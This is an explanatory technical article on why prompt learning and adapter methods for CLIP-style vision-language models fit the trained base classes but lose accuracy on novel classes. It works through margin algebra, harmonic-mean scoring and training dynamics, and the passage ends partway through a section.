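# Why prompts and adapters can fit a base task while degrading generalisation in vision-language models

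## Frozen models, prompts, adapters and the tests of generalisation

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images paired with text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million such pairs and can sort photographs into categories without labelled examples. A user supplies the category names, and the model picks the one that best fits each image. Its accuracy varies widely between datasets. *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella and Ben Ayed, 2024) reports that CLIP's ViT-B/16 version, which most adaptation studies use, has an accuracy of 92.9% on the everyday objects in Caltech101 and 24.7% on the aircraft types in FGVCAircraft.

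Someone who needs to tell aircraft apart will therefore want to adapt the model, usually with a handful of labelled images. Retraining large parts of the network on so little data can badly damage its accuracy. In *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) retrained the image half of a smaller CLIP on 16 images per class, and its accuracy on ImageNet, a dataset of 1,000 mostly everyday object classes, fell from 58.18% to 18.28%. The common alternative is to train a small module added to a frozen model, one whose original weights do not change during adaptation. This works well for the classes in the training images, but the adapted model often gets worse at other classes that the frozen model handled well, even when the module has only a few thousand parameters.

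### How CLIP scores an image against class names

CLIP has two encoders, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns text into a vector of the same dimension. Both vectors are then rescaled to length one, giving the image feature $f$ and the text feature $t$, so their cosine similarity is the dot product $f^\top t$. Pretraining used batches of 32,768 image-text pairs, raising this similarity for true pairs and lowering it for all mismatched pairs in the batch.

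To classify an image $x$ among $K$ classes, the user puts each class name into a handwritten prompt, a fixed phrase such as "a photo of a {class}", and runs the $K$ phrases through the text encoder. A softmax turns the $K$ cosines into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f^\top t_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(f^\top t_j/\tau)}$$

CLIP learned a small temperature $\tau$ in pretraining. The CLIP developers capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100, and *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives CLIP's score for a class as 100 times the cosine. Suppose an image has cosines of 0.27 with "dog", 0.25 with "fox" and 0.22 with "cat". The scores are 27, 25 and 22, and the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and under 1%. The 0.02 gap in cosine between "dog" and "fox" gives odds of about seven to one, and an update that raised the cosine for "fox" by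 0.03 would change the prediction to "fox". So tuning can change the model's prediction by moving features only slightly.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier. The $K$ text features are the classifier, and because they are made without any training images, the literature calls it a zero-shot classifier. Changing the text features therefore changes the classifier. The sum in the denominator runs over whichever names the user supplied, so the same image with the same features can be classified correctly against one list of names and incorrectly against a longer one.

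The wording of a prompt has a large effect on accuracy. "Boxer" alone could mean a dog or an athlete. The default template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over bare class names, and averaging the text features of 80 templates added another 3.5. Zhou and colleagues found that adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy on Caltech101 by more than five points. Since nobody can say in advance which wording is best, it is natural to learn it through training.

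### Where the small modules sit

That is the idea of Context Optimization, or CoOp, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2021 and which is the historical starting point for this line of work. CoOp throws out the words of the handwritten prompt and puts $M$ trainable vectors in their place:

$$[V]_1\,[V]_2 \dots [V]_M\,[\text{CLASS}]$$

Each vector has 512 entries, like the word embeddings that CLIP's text encoder normally receives. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The gradient runs back through the frozen text encoder to the vectors, and only the vectors change. All classes share them, while the last slot keeps the ordinary embedding of the class name. After training, anyone can put a new name in that slot and get a text feature for a class that had no training images. (There is also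 a variant with separate vectors for each class. It did better on some fine-grained datasets, but it has no vectors to offer a new class.)

With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and 16 shots (16 labelled training images per class), this learned prompt beat handwritten ones by about 15 points on average over 11 datasets. The gain was more than 45 points on the satellite images of EuroSAT but small on pets, and on the food photographs of Food101 the learned prompt did worse than the handwritten one. The learned vectors are hard to interpret. A few of the nearest vocabulary words seem relevant, such as "fluffy" and "paw" for pets, but the words make little sense together.

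Later methods also add learned prompts to the image encoder, alongside the vectors that represent image patches, and give several layers of each encoder a new set. Prompts added at several layers are called deep prompts. *MMLoP* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2026) writes the image and text prompts for layer $l$ as $P_v^{(l)}$ and $P_t^{(l)}$. The two sets can be independent or linked. MaPLe, a widely used deep-prompt method, computes the image prompts from the text prompts through linear maps, which contain nearly all of the method's 3.55 million parameters.

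An adapter is a small trainable module that changes the features or the classifier of a frozen model. The feature adapter that Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021) proposed in *CLIP-Adapter* sits after the image encoder. Two small linear layers with a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) between them compute a correction $A(f)$, and the adapter blends it with the original feature:

$$f^{*} = \alpha A(f) + (1-\alpha) f$$

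At $\alpha = 0$, this reduces to the frozen model. The best value tested was 0.2 for ImageNet and 0.6 for DTD, a texture dataset on which CLIP performs less well. TaskRes, an even simpler adapter from *Task Residual for Tuning Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2022), leaves the image features unchanged and adds one trained vector to each text feature, $t'_k = t_k + \alpha x_k$.

A cache works by comparison with stored examples. In Zhang, Fang and colleagues' *Tip-Adapter* (2021), the stored items are the features $F$ of all the training images and their labels $L$, written as rows with a single 1 in the column of the right class. A test image collects votes from the stored images it resembles, and these votes are added to the usual text-based scores, with $T$ holding the text features of the classes as its rows:

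$$\text{scores} = \alpha \exp\!\big(-\beta(1 - fF^\top)\big)L + fT^\top$$

Here $\beta$ sets how quickly a vote's weight falls with distance. The basic version needs no training, while a stronger version fine-tunes the stored features.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) works inside the encoders. It keeps a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that a layer computes $h = Wx + \gamma BAx$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. Zanella and Ben Ayed's method, CLIP-LoRA, uses rank-2 matrices on the query, key and value weights (the three input projections of an attention layer) at every layer of both encoders. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is identical to the frozen one when training begins. After training, the scaled product can be added to $W$, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

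The linear probe is older than all these methods and serves mostly as a baseline. It discards the text encoder and trains a new weight vector for each class on the frozen image features.

| Module | Trained parameters | Treatment of a class without training images |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt (CoOp, four vectors) | 2,048 (4 × 512) | New name goes through the trained prompt |
| Deep prompts in both encoders (PromptSRC) | about 46,000 | New name and image both pass through trained prompts |
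| LoRA (CLIP-LoRA, rank 2) | about 184,000 | New name and image both pass through changed encoders |
| Feature adapter (CLIP-Adapter, image side) | about 0.5 million (2 × 1,024 × 256) | Frozen text feature, changed image feature |
| One added vector per class (TaskRes, ImageNet) | about 1 million (1,000 × 1,024) | No trained vector; frozen text feature only |
| Cache with trained features (Tip-Adapter, ImageNet, 16 shots) | about 16 million (1,000 × 16 × 1,024) | No stored images, so no votes; text score only |
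| Linear probe (ImageNet) | about 1 million | Cannot score it |

The right-hand column probably matters more than the middle one. A linear probe cannot score a new class, but shared prompts, feature adapters and LoRA affect how new classes are scored, because every class name or every image passes through the trained part. The training loss does not measure this effect.

### Three tests

Most papers draw on the same 11 datasets. ImageNet and Caltech101 (100 classes) cover general objects. Five are fine-grained, covering 37 pet breeds, 196 car models, 102 flowers, 101 dishes and 100 aircraft types. The others are SUN397 (397 kinds of scene), UCF101 (101 human actions, shown in the middle frames of videos), DTD (47 textures) and EuroSAT (10 types of land seen from above).

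*Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the base-to-novel test. The test splits each dataset's classes into two equal groups, base and novel. Training uses 16 images from each base class and none from the novel classes. The two groups are scored separately, so the model classifies an image from a novel class using only the names of the novel classes. The paper, usually called CoCoOp after its method, made CoOp's loss of accuracy on novel classes widely known.

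Cross-dataset transfer involves a larger shift. The module trains on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, again with 16 shots, and is then tested on the other ten datasets without further training. The class names change, and often the kind of image does too.

The domain-shift test keeps the same classes but changes the kind of image, such as from photograph to sketch. A model trained on ImageNet is then tested on ImageNetV2 (new photographs gathered by the original procedure), ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A (photographs selected because existing classifiers got them wrong) and ImageNet-R (works such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures). The last two each cover 200 of the 1,000 classes.

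CoOp's average results differ considerably between tests. All the figures here are for ViT-B/16 with 16 shots. They come from Zhou and colleagues, except the frozen model's average on the ten other datasets, which Cui, Xiao and colleagues (2025) list in *Generalizable Prompt Learning of CLIP*.

| What the model is tested on | Frozen CLIP (%) | CoOp (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images of base classes | 69.34 | 82.69 | +13.35 |
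| Novel classes of the same dataset | 74.22 | 63.22 | −11.00 |
| Ten other datasets | 65.12 | 63.88 | −1.24 |
| Four shifted versions of ImageNet | 57.18 | 59.28 | +2.10 |

CoOp loses accuracy on novel classes in all 11 datasets. The loss is a quarter of a percentage point on ImageNet but more than 21 points on the action classes of UCF101, where accuracy falls from 77.50% to 56.05%. Food101 is unusual because CoOp also falls below the frozen model on the base classes. Zhou and colleagues had already noticed weak results there in 2021 and attributed them to noisy training labels.

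The fair comparison for CoOp on novel classes is with the frozen model on the same classes, and CoOp scores 11 points lower. The drop of almost 20 points from CoOp's 82.69 on base classes to its 63.22 on novel classes is not a fair measure, because the two halves are not equally hard. The frozen model, which trained on neither, does about five points better on the novel half. Even the frozen model had some help, because its handwritten prompts were tuned with all the classes in view.

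Keeping the module small does not by itself protect generalisation. Within CoOp, there is slight evidence that larger modules do more damage. On ImageNet, going from 4 vectors to 60 lowered novel accuracy from 67.88% to 65.34%. This pattern does not hold across methods. In the comparison by Ghiasvand and colleagues, MaPLe trains more than 1,700 times as many parameters as the four-vector CoOp, yet it averages 75.14% on novel classes, slightly above the frozen model.

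### What the harmonic mean hides

Papers usually compress the base-to-novel test into one number, the harmonic mean (HM) of base accuracy $B$ and novel accuracy $N$:

$$\text{HM} = \frac{2BN}{B+N}$$

The harmonic mean of base and novel accuracy is $2 \times 69.34 \times 74.22 / 143.56 = 71.70$ for the frozen model and $2 \times 82.69 \times 63.22 / 145.91 = 71.66$ for CoOp. By this measure the two are practically tied, although the frozen model is 11 points better on novel classes and CoOp is 13 points better on base classes.

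The harmonic mean is supposed to punish imbalance, so why doesn't it separate them? A little algebra helps:

$$\text{HM} = \frac{B+N}{2} - \frac{(B-N)^2}{2(B+N)}$$

The score is the ordinary average minus a penalty for the gap. CoOp's average is 72.96, and its gap of nearly 20 points lowers its score by only 1.30. The frozen model's average is 71.78 and its penalty is 0.08, so CoOp's larger penalty almost exactly cancels its higher average. The penalty grows with the square of the gap, so it is large only when either accuracy is very low.

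The tie also depends on when the averaging is done. The published HM is calculated from $B$ and $N$ after each has been averaged over the 11 datasets. Calculating the HM for each dataset and then averaging gives 71.59 for the frozen model and 70.83 for CoOp, a deficit of 0.76 points. Published tables also don't always agree on the inputs. Cui and colleagues list CoOp at 67.99% on novel classes with an HM of 74.60, while Ghiasvand and colleagues repeat the original 63.22 and 71.66. An HM is therefore hard to interpret without $B$, $N$ and the frozen model's scores from the same set-up.

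Zhou and colleagues also measured accuracy with all the class names, base and novel, in a single list, and got 65.22% for the frozen model and 65.55% for CoOp. This was another near tie, and it led them to remark that CoOp needs training data to reach the accuracy the frozen model already has.

### Three meanings of generalisation

In 2021 Zhou and colleagues wrote of CoOp's scores on the shifted ImageNets that "the learned prompts are also generalizable". In 2022 the same four researchers wrote that CoOp's learned context "is not generalizable to wider unseen classes". The two statements are consistent because the first is about new domains with the same classes and the second is about new classes.

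Generalisation has another sense, the oldest in machine learning, which is performance on new images of the classes in the training set. This is what Zanella and Ben Ayed measure when they say that few-shot methods have improved the "generalization capabilities" of these models. CLIP-LoRA does very well in this sense, averaging 83.0% over the 11 datasets at 16 shots, against 65.1% for the frozen model. *GLAD* (2025), a later paper on LoRA for vision-language models, criticises this evaluation for mostly avoiding domain shift and leaving the method's wider generalisation unexplored. In the base-to-novel test, Ghiasvand and colleagues list CLIP-LoRA at 85.32% on base classes, higher than CoOp, and at 70.63% on novel classes, about three and a half points below the frozen model.

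## How training on some classes changes the scores of others

CoOp's training loss includes no novel class names, yet accuracy on novel classes falls because they share a prompt with the base classes. *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (Sang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how training optimises the context on base classes and testing then applies the same context to new ones. Every change to the prompt therefore also affects the scores of novel classes.

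### From the prompt to the margin

A prediction depends on margins, the differences between the scores of pairs of classes. For an image with feature $f$, the margin of class $C$ over class $D$ is

$$m_{CD} = f^\top (t_C - t_D)$$

and the model classifies an image of class $C$ correctly when its margin over every other class is positive. CoOp leaves $f$ alone, so it can change a margin only by moving the text features.

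Some movements make no difference. Suppose tuning added the same vector $a$ to the text features of all classes, and ignore for now the rescaling to length one. Then

$$f^\top(t_C + a) - f^\top(t_D + a) = f^\top(t_C - t_D)$$

and the margin stays where it was. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the loss would not change either. CoOp's gain of 13 points on base classes must therefore come from text features that move differently for different classes, although the prompt is the same for all of them. This can happen because the text encoder's attention layers mix the prompt vectors with the class name, so one prompt can push "daisy" one way and "thistle" another. (Rescaling has a class-dependent effect of its own, since the same added vector turns different features by different angles.)

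To see what follows, put all the numbers in the prompt, 2,048 of them for four vectors, into one long vector, and let $d$ be a small change to it. The text feature of class $C$ then changes by about $J_C d$. Here $J_C$ is the encoder's Jacobian for that class: the table of derivatives of the unit-length text feature with respect to each number in the prompt. To first order, the margin changes by

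$$\Delta m_{CD} \approx f^\top (J_C - J_D)\, d = g_{CD}^\top d, \qquad g_{CD} = (J_C - J_D)^\top f$$

The vector $g_{CD}$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the prompt. It depends on the image and both class names. Moving the prompt along $g_{CD}$ raises the margin fastest, and moving it at right angles to $g_{CD}$ has no first-order effect on the margin.

Training chooses $d$. For an image of base class $y$, differentiating the cross-entropy loss gives the gradient-descent step

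$$d = \frac{\eta}{\tau} \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\, g_{yk}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class $k$, and the sum runs over base classes only. Each step is thus a weighted sum of base sensitivities. Its effect on a novel margin is its dot product with the novel sensitivity. If the two point in similar directions, training on the base classes helps the novel ones as well. If they point in opposing directions, the novel margin shrinks. The loss has no term that favours one outcome over the other.

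In an invented example, the prompt has two numbers instead of 2,048. The sensitivity is $(1, 0.2)$ for a base pair and $(-0.5, 0.8)$ for a novel pair. The margins start at 0.02 and 0.04, so the model classifies both images correctly at first. Training takes four steps, each 0.05 times the base pair's sensitivity.

| Steps taken | Base margin | Novel margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.023 |
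| 2 | 0.124 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.176 | −0.011 |
| 4 | 0.228 | −0.028 |

The model's prediction for the novel image switches from the right class to the wrong one at the third step. With CLIP's multiplier of 100, the odds start at about 55 to one for the right class and end at about 16 to one for the wrong one.

This damage was avoidable. The four steps add up to a change of $(0.2, 0.04)$. A change of $(0.16, 0.24)$ would have given the same base margin, 0.228, and the same base loss, while raising the novel margin to 0.152. Gradient descent produces the harmful change because it achieves the same base gain with a smaller change.

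A real prompt has much more of this freedom. The base-to-novel test on EuroSAT has five base classes and 80 training images, and each image has four margins over wrong classes. The sensitivities of these 320 margins span at most 320 of the prompt's 2,048 dimensions, so many different prompts fit the training images equally well and could treat the novel classes differently. More base classes remove the surplus dimensions, but performance on the novel classes still depends on whether their sensitivities resemble the base ones. The 51 base classes of Flowers102 supply 40,800 training margins, and CoOp still loses 18 points on the novel flowers.

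The approximation holds for small changes. The Jacobians also change over a whole training run, so the formula describes each step better than the total change. It does fit CoOp's gain on the shifted versions of ImageNet, which otherwise looks odd. The class names stay the same in those versions, so $(J_C - J_D)d$ is the same for a sketch as for a photograph, and only $f$ differs.

### Novel margins do move

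Wang, Li and Wei (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, studied how CoOp affects class names outside its training set. They measured the spread of text features as the average distance from each feature to its nearest neighbours. On UCF101, training on the base classes spread out the text features of both base and novel classes. On DTD, the gap between the highest score and the average of the others widened for both groups. Only the prompt changed, so it must have caused the effect on the novel classes.

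In their explanation, the cross-entropy loss pushes each image away from every wrong class, and because the image features are fixed, the text features spread out instead. This accounts for the base classes, but extending it to novel classes requires the text encoder to respond to the new prompt in a broadly similar way when the class name is new.

Spreading alone would not lower accuracy. If every margin grew by half, the model would become more confident, but its predictions would stay the same. Wang and colleagues set out to explain this kind of overconfidence in CoOp, whose predicted probabilities on novel classes exceed the share of answers it gets right. They describe its accuracy on those classes as nearly unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the 21-point loss on UCF101 that Zhou and colleagues reported. A loss that large can occur only if some margins change sign, as in the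 invented example.

Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, also find inflated margins and overconfidence on novel classes. On base classes, however, they report that tuning tightens margins and leaves the model underconfident, while Wang and colleagues find that CoOp widens margins and stays well calibrated. Sharifdeen and colleagues' main evidence is a correlation: calibration error on novel classes rises with the variability of the margins. They also ran a trial that comes closer to an experiment, in which they added only a loss term that rewards large margins on the base training images. Calibration error on novel classes could then increase, as one would expect if training that enlarges base margins also affects novel ones.

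### Is distance from the frozen features the cause?

In *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023) measured how far CoOp's text features were from those of the handwritten prompt on each of the 11 datasets. Novel accuracy fell by a larger percentage where the distance was greater, as expected if moving the text features causes the harm. DTD had the greatest distance and the largest relative fall, with novel accuracy dropping 20.63%, from 59.90% with the frozen model to 47.54% with CoOp.

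Eleven data points are few, and their values vary between training runs. Yao and colleagues used their own run of CoOp, which scored almost five percentage points higher on novel classes than the original. In the original run, the steepest relative fall is about 39%, on FGVCAircraft, and the fall on DTD is about 31%. The datasets also differ in ways that could affect both quantities. For example, CLIP is weak on the textures in DTD, so training has more to correct and may move the features further. The novel textures may also have little in common with the base ones. Yao and colleagues attribute the large losses on DTD, EuroSAT and UCF101 to the gap between seen and new classes.

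Changing the distance deliberately gives better evidence. KgCoOp, which Yao and colleagues built on their measurement, penalises the distance during training. Raising the penalty weight from 0 to 8 cut the measured distance from 0.18 to 0.006 and raised the harmonic mean from 75.38 to 77.0. The penalty covers only base-class names, yet novel accuracy rose by more than five points on average over the datasets, so a constraint applied to base classes can also help novel classes through the shared prompt. Yao and colleagues also tried penalising movement of the prompt vectors instead. Novel accuracy then reached only 70.67%, against 73.6% with the penalty on text features, and base accuracy was also lower. This fits the derivation, in which the size of $d$ matters less than the change it produces in the encoder's output.

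A penalty of this kind also holds back training in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of movement in the novel features. Wang and colleagues came closer by leaving the base-class features free and penalising movement only in the features of other nouns, taken from the lexical database WordNet. CoOp's calibration error fell by an average of 8.09% over the 11 datasets, while accuracy stayed the same or improved. So there is decent evidence that movement outside the base classes causes the overconfidence. The evidence that distance itself causes the loss of accuracy is weaker.

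### Drift into unused directions

Distance treats all directions alike, whereas the derivation suggests that direction matters. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold*, measure a more specific kind of drift: movement into directions that the frozen features hardly use. They take the frozen image features of all the test images from the novel classes, subtract the mean, and find the 64 directions in which these features vary most (their principal components). With $P$ as the projection onto those directions, $Z$ as the frozen features and $H$ as the tuned ones, both with the frozen mean subtracted, the drift is

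$$\Delta = \frac{\|H(I-P)\|_F^2}{\|H\|_F^2} - \frac{\|Z(I-P)\|_F^2}{\|Z\|_F^2}$$

Each fraction is the share of the features' total squared length, or energy, that lies outside the 64 main directions. If that share were 20% for the frozen features and 33% for the tuned ones, the drift would be 0.13.

That is close to the average for MaPLe, 0.1257. Yang and colleagues' method, ManiPT, averages 0.0020 and has higher novel accuracy than MaPLe on every dataset. They conclude that staying near the frozen features protects generalisation. But the two methods differ in many other ways, including ManiPT's use of class descriptions from a language model. ManiPT also adds the frozen features back to the tuned ones before the measurement, so its low drift results largely from its design.

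Comparing datasets within a single method avoids this problem. The paper plots novel accuracy against drift across the datasets, but accuracy depends heavily on how hard each dataset is. Comparing MaPLe's drift with its change in novel accuracy from the frozen model accounts for that difficulty.

| Dataset | MaPLe's drift | Change in novel accuracy from frozen CLIP (points) |
|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 0.171 | +1.16 |
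| FGVCAircraft | 0.162 | −0.68 |
| StanfordCars | 0.152 | −0.89 |
| EuroSAT | 0.145 | +9.18 |
| Flowers102 | 0.138 | −5.34 |
| SUN397 | 0.129 | +3.35 |
| ImageNet | 0.125 | +2.40 |
| DTD | 0.114 | −0.72 |
| Caltech101 | 0.091 | +0.36 |
| OxfordPets | 0.084 | +0.50 |
| Food101 | 0.072 | +0.83 |

How far MaPLe drifts on a dataset has essentially no relation to how much it gains or loses there, with a correlation of about 0.05. It drifts most on UCF101 and still gains. Its drift is almost the same on EuroSAT and Flowers102, but it gains nine points on EuroSAT and loses five on Flowers102.

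CoOp is an even clearer counterexample. It doesn't change the image features, so its drift on this measure is zero, yet it loses 11 points on novel classes.

The margin formula shows why the drift measure can miss the harm. When a method moves the image feature by $\Delta f$, the margin gains a second term, $\Delta f^\top (t_C - t_D)$. Movement within the 64 directions can change this term enough to reverse the ranking of two classes while drift stays at zero, and movement outside them changes the term only if the two text features also differ there. Drift also depends on the number of directions used. With 256 directions, MaPLe's average falls to 0.0713, and EuroSAT's drift falls from 0.145 to 0.045.

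### Shortcut features

Yang and colleagues also propose an explanation for why training would move features in a harmful direction. They write the change in a feature as $\delta = \delta^{Q} + \delta^{S}$, where $\delta^{Q}$ is the change along directions that pretraining supports and that carry over to other classes, and $\delta^{S}$ is the change along shortcut directions. Shortcuts are cues, such as a background or a texture artefact, that separate the few training images but have no lasting connection to the class. They argue that with little data, relying on shortcuts lowers the loss as much as relying on anything else, so $\delta^{S}$ grows.

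Background cues are a hazard with 16 images per class, but this account has two weaknesses. First, the paper gives no way to compute the two sets of directions, so nobody has measured how much of the change is a shortcut. Second, CoOp gains 13 points on new images of the base classes, where a cue that held only in the training images would fail. Any shortcut that explains the loss on novel classes must therefore also work on base-class images outside the training set.

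A shared prompt can harm novel classes even when it relies on a cue that is valid for the base classes. Suppose the base flowers in a dataset differ mainly in colour and the novel ones mainly in petal shape. A prompt that makes the encoder emphasise colour suits the base flowers, but it may shrink the margins between the novel ones. Shortcuts may add to the damage.

### Why few parameters are not a safeguard

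Experiments with wrong labels also suggest that memorising training images is not CoOp's main problem. In *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained on 16 images per class and replaced a share of the labels with random wrong ones. They got the following accuracies on UCF101.

| Trained part | All labels correct (%) | Half the labels wrong (%) |
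|---|---|---|
| Shared prompt only | 73.12 | 60.93 |
| Class-name embeddings only | 72.73 | 44.55 |
| Shared prompt and class-name embeddings | 73.02 | 40.42 |
| Linear classifier started from the text features | 71.87 | 38.01 |

With clean labels, the four methods score almost the same. With half the labels wrong, the shared prompt drops 12 points and the others drop at least 28. Wu and colleagues credit the fixed class names, which preserve the relations between classes that the text encoder has learned. A prompt shared by all classes cannot easily fit one mislabelled image, because doing so would disturb the scores of the other classes. Sharing therefore protects against label noise, but in the base-to-novel test it also means that each update affects classes the loss does not cover.

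The first-order formula does not include the number of parameters, so a prompt with a single trainable number could do the same harm if raising that number helped the base pair and hurt the novel pair. That prompt would have no harmless alternative, unlike the two-number prompt in the invented example. Real prompts with more trainable parameters don't necessarily generalise worse either. CoCoOp, which adds a small network that adjusts the prompt to each image, trains slightly more parameters than the 60-vector CoOp, but it scored five points higher on the novel half of ImageNet in tests by Zhou and colleagues, at 70.43%.

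Learning theory does give guarantees for prompts, but they answer a different question. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, studied prompts made of ordinary vocabulary tokens, with a separate prompt for each class. With $K$ classes, $L$ tokens per prompt and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^{LK}$ possible classifiers. With probability $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training images, all of them satisfy

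$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{LK \ln V + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A tighter version, called a PAC-Bayes bound, uses how improbable the chosen prompts are under a language model instead of the number of classifiers. For handwritten ImageNet prompts and a large version of CLIP, it guarantees an error of at most 31.9%. For a bound of this kind, that is unusually close to the actual test error of 25.6%.

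The guarantee assumes that test images come from the same distribution as the training images, and that distribution contains only the $K$ training classes. It explains why a prompt tuned on a training set can still do well on new images of those classes, but it does not cover novel classes.

The guarantee is also hard to apply to CoOp on the base classes. Akinwande and colleagues note that trainable vectors are harder to analyse than words. By a crude count, 2,048 numbers stored at 16 bits each allow $2^{32768}$ prompts. With the 8,000 training images of ImageNet's base half, the square-root term alone comes to about 1.19, or an error of 119%. Even for prompts made of words, the bounds loosen when data are scarce. With 20 images per class on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, the guaranteed maximum error was 63.4% and the actual error 13.8%. A linear probe had a meaningless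 bound of 259% and an actual error of 3.8%.

Yang and colleagues prove a bound for ManiPT that also assumes test images come from the training distribution. A guarantee for novel classes would need an assumption about how the encoder responds to the prompt when the class name is new, and neither proof includes one.

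## What changes between early and late training

If every training step moves the novel margins along with the base ones, the harm should depend on how long training lasts. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overfitting in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) tracked CoOp's test accuracy by epoch (one pass through the training images). On Caltech101, accuracy on the base classes rose for about 10 epochs and then declined over the remaining 40, while accuracy on the novel classes fell throughout. The training loss kept improving, so it did not reveal either decline.

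A decline on new images of the base classes is ordinary overfitting. A decline on novel classes can happen without it.

### Early and late directions

To find out whether CoOp learns something different late in training, Ma and colleagues trained a prompt of 16 vectors for 50 epochs and saved it after every epoch. They separately computed the principal components of the prompts from epochs 1 to 10 and from epochs 31 to 50. In each stage, a single direction accounted for about 90% of the variation, so the prompt was moving roughly along a straight line.

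The two lines were almost at right angles. The inner product of the two unit vectors would be 1 or −1 if they were parallel. It was −0.010 on Caltech101, −0.012 on OxfordPets, −0.055 on StanfordCars and −0.056 on DTD. (The minus signs mean nothing, since a principal component can point either way along its line.)

Late training clearly doesn't continue in the early direction, but that would also be true if the prompt were drifting harmlessly. The prompt contains 16 × 512 = 8,192 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have an inner product with a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{8192} \approx 0.011$.

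Retraining is a better test. Ma and colleagues started CoOp again from the same initial prompt and changed the update to

$$v \leftarrow v - \eta\, U^\top U\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}$$

where $v$ is the whole prompt as one long vector, $L$ is the training loss, $\eta$ is the learning rate and the rows of $U$ are the principal directions from one of the two stages. Multiplying by $U^\top U$ keeps the part of the gradient that lies along those directions and removes the rest. They ran this on Caltech101 with one shot. With the early directions, accuracy on new images of the base classes climbed to its best value and stayed there. With the late directions it rose and then fell, much as in ordinary CoOp.

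They conclude that CoOp learns features that generalise in the early stage and spurious ones later. The run with late directions complicates this conclusion because its accuracy also rises at first. They attribute this rise to the analysis ignoring the order of the saved prompts, so that it recovers a line but not which way the prompt moved along it. But if moving along the late line can help for a while, the harm must also depend on how far the prompt moves.

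In a one-shot check on Food101, restricting training to a subspace helped only when the directions came from early in the run. A subspace built from the first 10 epochs gave an accuracy of 77.18%, one from the first 20 gave 75.83%, and one from all 50 gave 74.45%, about the same as ordinary CoOp's 74.52%. The benefit therefore probably doesn't come simply from having fewer directions to move in.

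The gradient formula from the previous section suggests one reason the direction changes. Each wrong class $k$ contributes to a step in proportion to its probability $p_k$. Early in training, many images contribute. Later, an image whose correct class has a probability of 99.9% has a total weight of 0.001, while one still at 40% has a weight of 0.6, 600 times as much. Late steps therefore depend mostly on images that the prompt still fits poorly, which are more likely to be unusual or mislabelled. Ma and colleagues instead attribute the change to the text encoder's Jacobian. They treat the loss's gradient with respect to the text features as constant because the images and class names are fixed, but that gradient contains $p_k$, which changes throughout training. Their experiment does not separate the two causes.

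### What the projection repairs

Ma and colleagues turned the early-direction run into a method called Subspace Prompt Tuning (SubPT). It trains CoOp once to find the early directions, then again with the gradient projected onto them. They tried it in the base-to-novel test with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and four shots.

| Classes tested | Frozen CLIP (%) | CoOp (%) | CoOp with SubPT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
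| Base, average of 11 datasets | 65.17 | 72.10 | 72.57 |
| Novel, average of 11 datasets | 69.05 | 58.75 | 62.30 |
| Novel, SUN397 | 70.51 | 62.20 | 68.14 |
| Novel, UCF101 | 69.82 | 57.33 | 63.01 |
| Novel, Flowers102 | 73.97 | 63.55 | 63.22 |
| Novel, EuroSAT | 66.18 | 35.67 | 40.79 |

The projection, which lets the prompt move only in the early directions, recovers 3.55 of the 10.30 points CoOp loses on novel classes, or about a third. Adding a loss term that keeps text features close to the frozen ones raises the novel-class average to 66.91%, still below the frozen model's.

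Ma and colleagues saw no overfitting on Flowers102 or EuroSAT, so they treated the whole run on each as the early stage. Yet CoOp loses 10 points on the novel classes of Flowers102 and 30 on those of EuroSAT. A model can therefore keep its accuracy on the base classes to the end of training and still get much worse on the novel ones.

SubPT also requires choosing when the early stage ends. Ma and colleagues set it at 10 epochs for one-shot training and 30 for four-shot, with exceptions for particular datasets. Since accuracy on the training images never falls, they must have used other images to identify the exceptions.

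### A first phase that helps both groups

In the Caltech101 run, novel accuracy falls from the start. Farina, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Two Stages*, found a more encouraging pattern when they tuned other parts of the model. They compared LoRA with two techniques that train a small share of CLIP's own parameters. BitFit trains the bias terms, the constants each layer adds. LayerNorm tuning trains the scales and shifts CLIP applies after standardising a layer's activations. Both change some of the original weights, so the model is not strictly frozen. BitFit has about 125,000 trainable parameters here and LayerNorm tuning 61,000, both fewer than LoRA.

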